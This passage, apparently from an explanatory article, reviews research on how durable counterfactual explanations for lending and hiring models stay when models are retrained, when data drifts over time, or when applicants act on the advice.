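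More durable counterfactuals were usually further from the original input. On HELOC, however, APΔS found counterfactuals that were both closer and far more durable than those from the nearest-input search, which evidently had not found the nearest ones. The strict version of RobX produced counterfactuals 43 percent further away than the balanced version did, with almost no gain in durability. A lender that sets a robust method's threshold too high could therefore lose most of the method's benefit to applicants.

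The validity figures can also omit failures on the original model. On a wine-quality dataset, only 73 percent of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid before the update. Of those, 93 percent remained valid afterward, so 68 percent of requests produced a counterfactual that was valid both times.

### Does staying near the data help?

Models trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions where there are many examples and to differ more where there are few. In the payslip example, the realistic counterfactual is a job with payslips, which works whichever of the two features a retrained model uses.

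According to *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Pawelczyk and colleagues proved in 2020 that counterfactuals on the data manifold are more likely to stay valid under alternative models than those closest to the original input. In their experiments, the counterfactuals on the manifold stayed valid more often, though still well below 100 percent of the time, and required larger changes to the input.

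The benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba supports the same conclusion. Counterfactuals that copied the nearest approved example from the training data remained valid 82 to 95 percent of the time across the four datasets, compared with 52 to 68 percent for the nearest-input search. But they also required larger changes to the input, so their greater distance from the decision boundary may explain some of the gain.

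A realistic counterfactual can still fail when the model changes. In the score example, an applicant with a score of 50 or 51 may be realistic, but a higher threshold would still exclude them. On three of the four datasets, the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid was 12 to 18 percentage points lower when they were copied from existing examples than when they came from the robust methods, at similar distances. RobX also uses approved people from the training data, but it checks that the model's approval is stable around them.

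Rawal and colleagues class the method by Ustun and colleagues as one that stays close to the data, but they found no consistent benefit from it. With the support vector machine, it failed 3 percent of the time on the bail data, compared with 100 percent for the nearest-input search, but on the credit data it failed 100 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the search. These results are weak evidence about whether staying close to the data manifold helps, because the method restricts each feature to values found in the data without requiring the combination to be realistic.

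Upadhyay and colleagues state a theorem that even counterfactuals on the data manifold have some minimum probability of failure when the data follow a normal distribution. Their bound doesn't depend on the size of the model change, so it can't hold for very small changes, which invalidate almost no counterfactuals. The weaker claim that realistic counterfactuals can fail still holds, as the score example shows.

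Some newer methods aim for both realism and durability. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) searches for inputs that are plausible given the data and that would get the desired outcome from a chosen share of retrained models, such as 90 percent. This seems a more direct way to make counterfactuals durable than adding a generator and hoping that realistic inputs will stay valid.

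### How closely simulated retraining resembles real updates

The experiments above each leave out part of what happens in a real update. Rawal et al. and Upadhyay et al. used real differences between datasets but tested few new models. Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark included many new models, all made from the same four datasets. Even the "added" data came from the same source as the training data, so the benchmark did not test changes over time, and RobX's near-perfect score may not hold after a change such as a recession.

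A counterfactual can also fail when the model stays the same. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies trends in applicants' features. Suppose the applicant with a score of 40 follows advice that should add 10 points, but rising living costs meanwhile take away 3. Their score is then 47, so the bank refuses them under the old threshold of 50.

De Toni and colleagues proved that any fixed safety margin will be too small for some combination of trend and delay. In their simulations, they trained a model once and applied its advice up to 100 time steps later. The stronger the trend, the more often existing robust methods failed. Their own method forecasts what the person's features will be when the action takes effect and plans for that point. This works better if the forecast is good, but in the artificial tests they assumed exact knowledge of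 the causal relations, which a bank can't have.

Applicants can also change the data by following the advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good programmers are often active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the company advises rejected applicants to be more active there. Many of them use tools that post automatically. By the time the company retrains its model, GitHub activity no longer predicts skill, and the new model rejects the people who took the advice. A larger safety margin wouldn't help, because additional activity wouldn't predict skill either.

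König and colleagues simulated this for college admissions, using a causal model fitted to real student data. After retraining, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80 percent. The rate did not fall in any of their settings for people who had followed advice to change only causes of the outcome, for example by learning to program. The drop was so large partly because every rejected applicant in the simulation followed the advice, and because changing a mere sign of ability was easier than changing a cause.

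Advice about causes can also fail, at least in theory. In one constructed example, a company rejects only people who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, and these people tend to be less self-reliant. If they all get degrees, degree holders become less qualified on average. An updated model would reject everyone with a degree once these new graduates made up 20 percent of its data.

None of these studies followed a deployed model through its real updates. A bank that keeps its old models could come closer to this by generating counterfactuals with a model from three years ago and running them through every later version. The test would include real changes in the economy and the bank's policies. It would still miss the effect of applicants acting on the counterfactuals, because no applicant would have received them.
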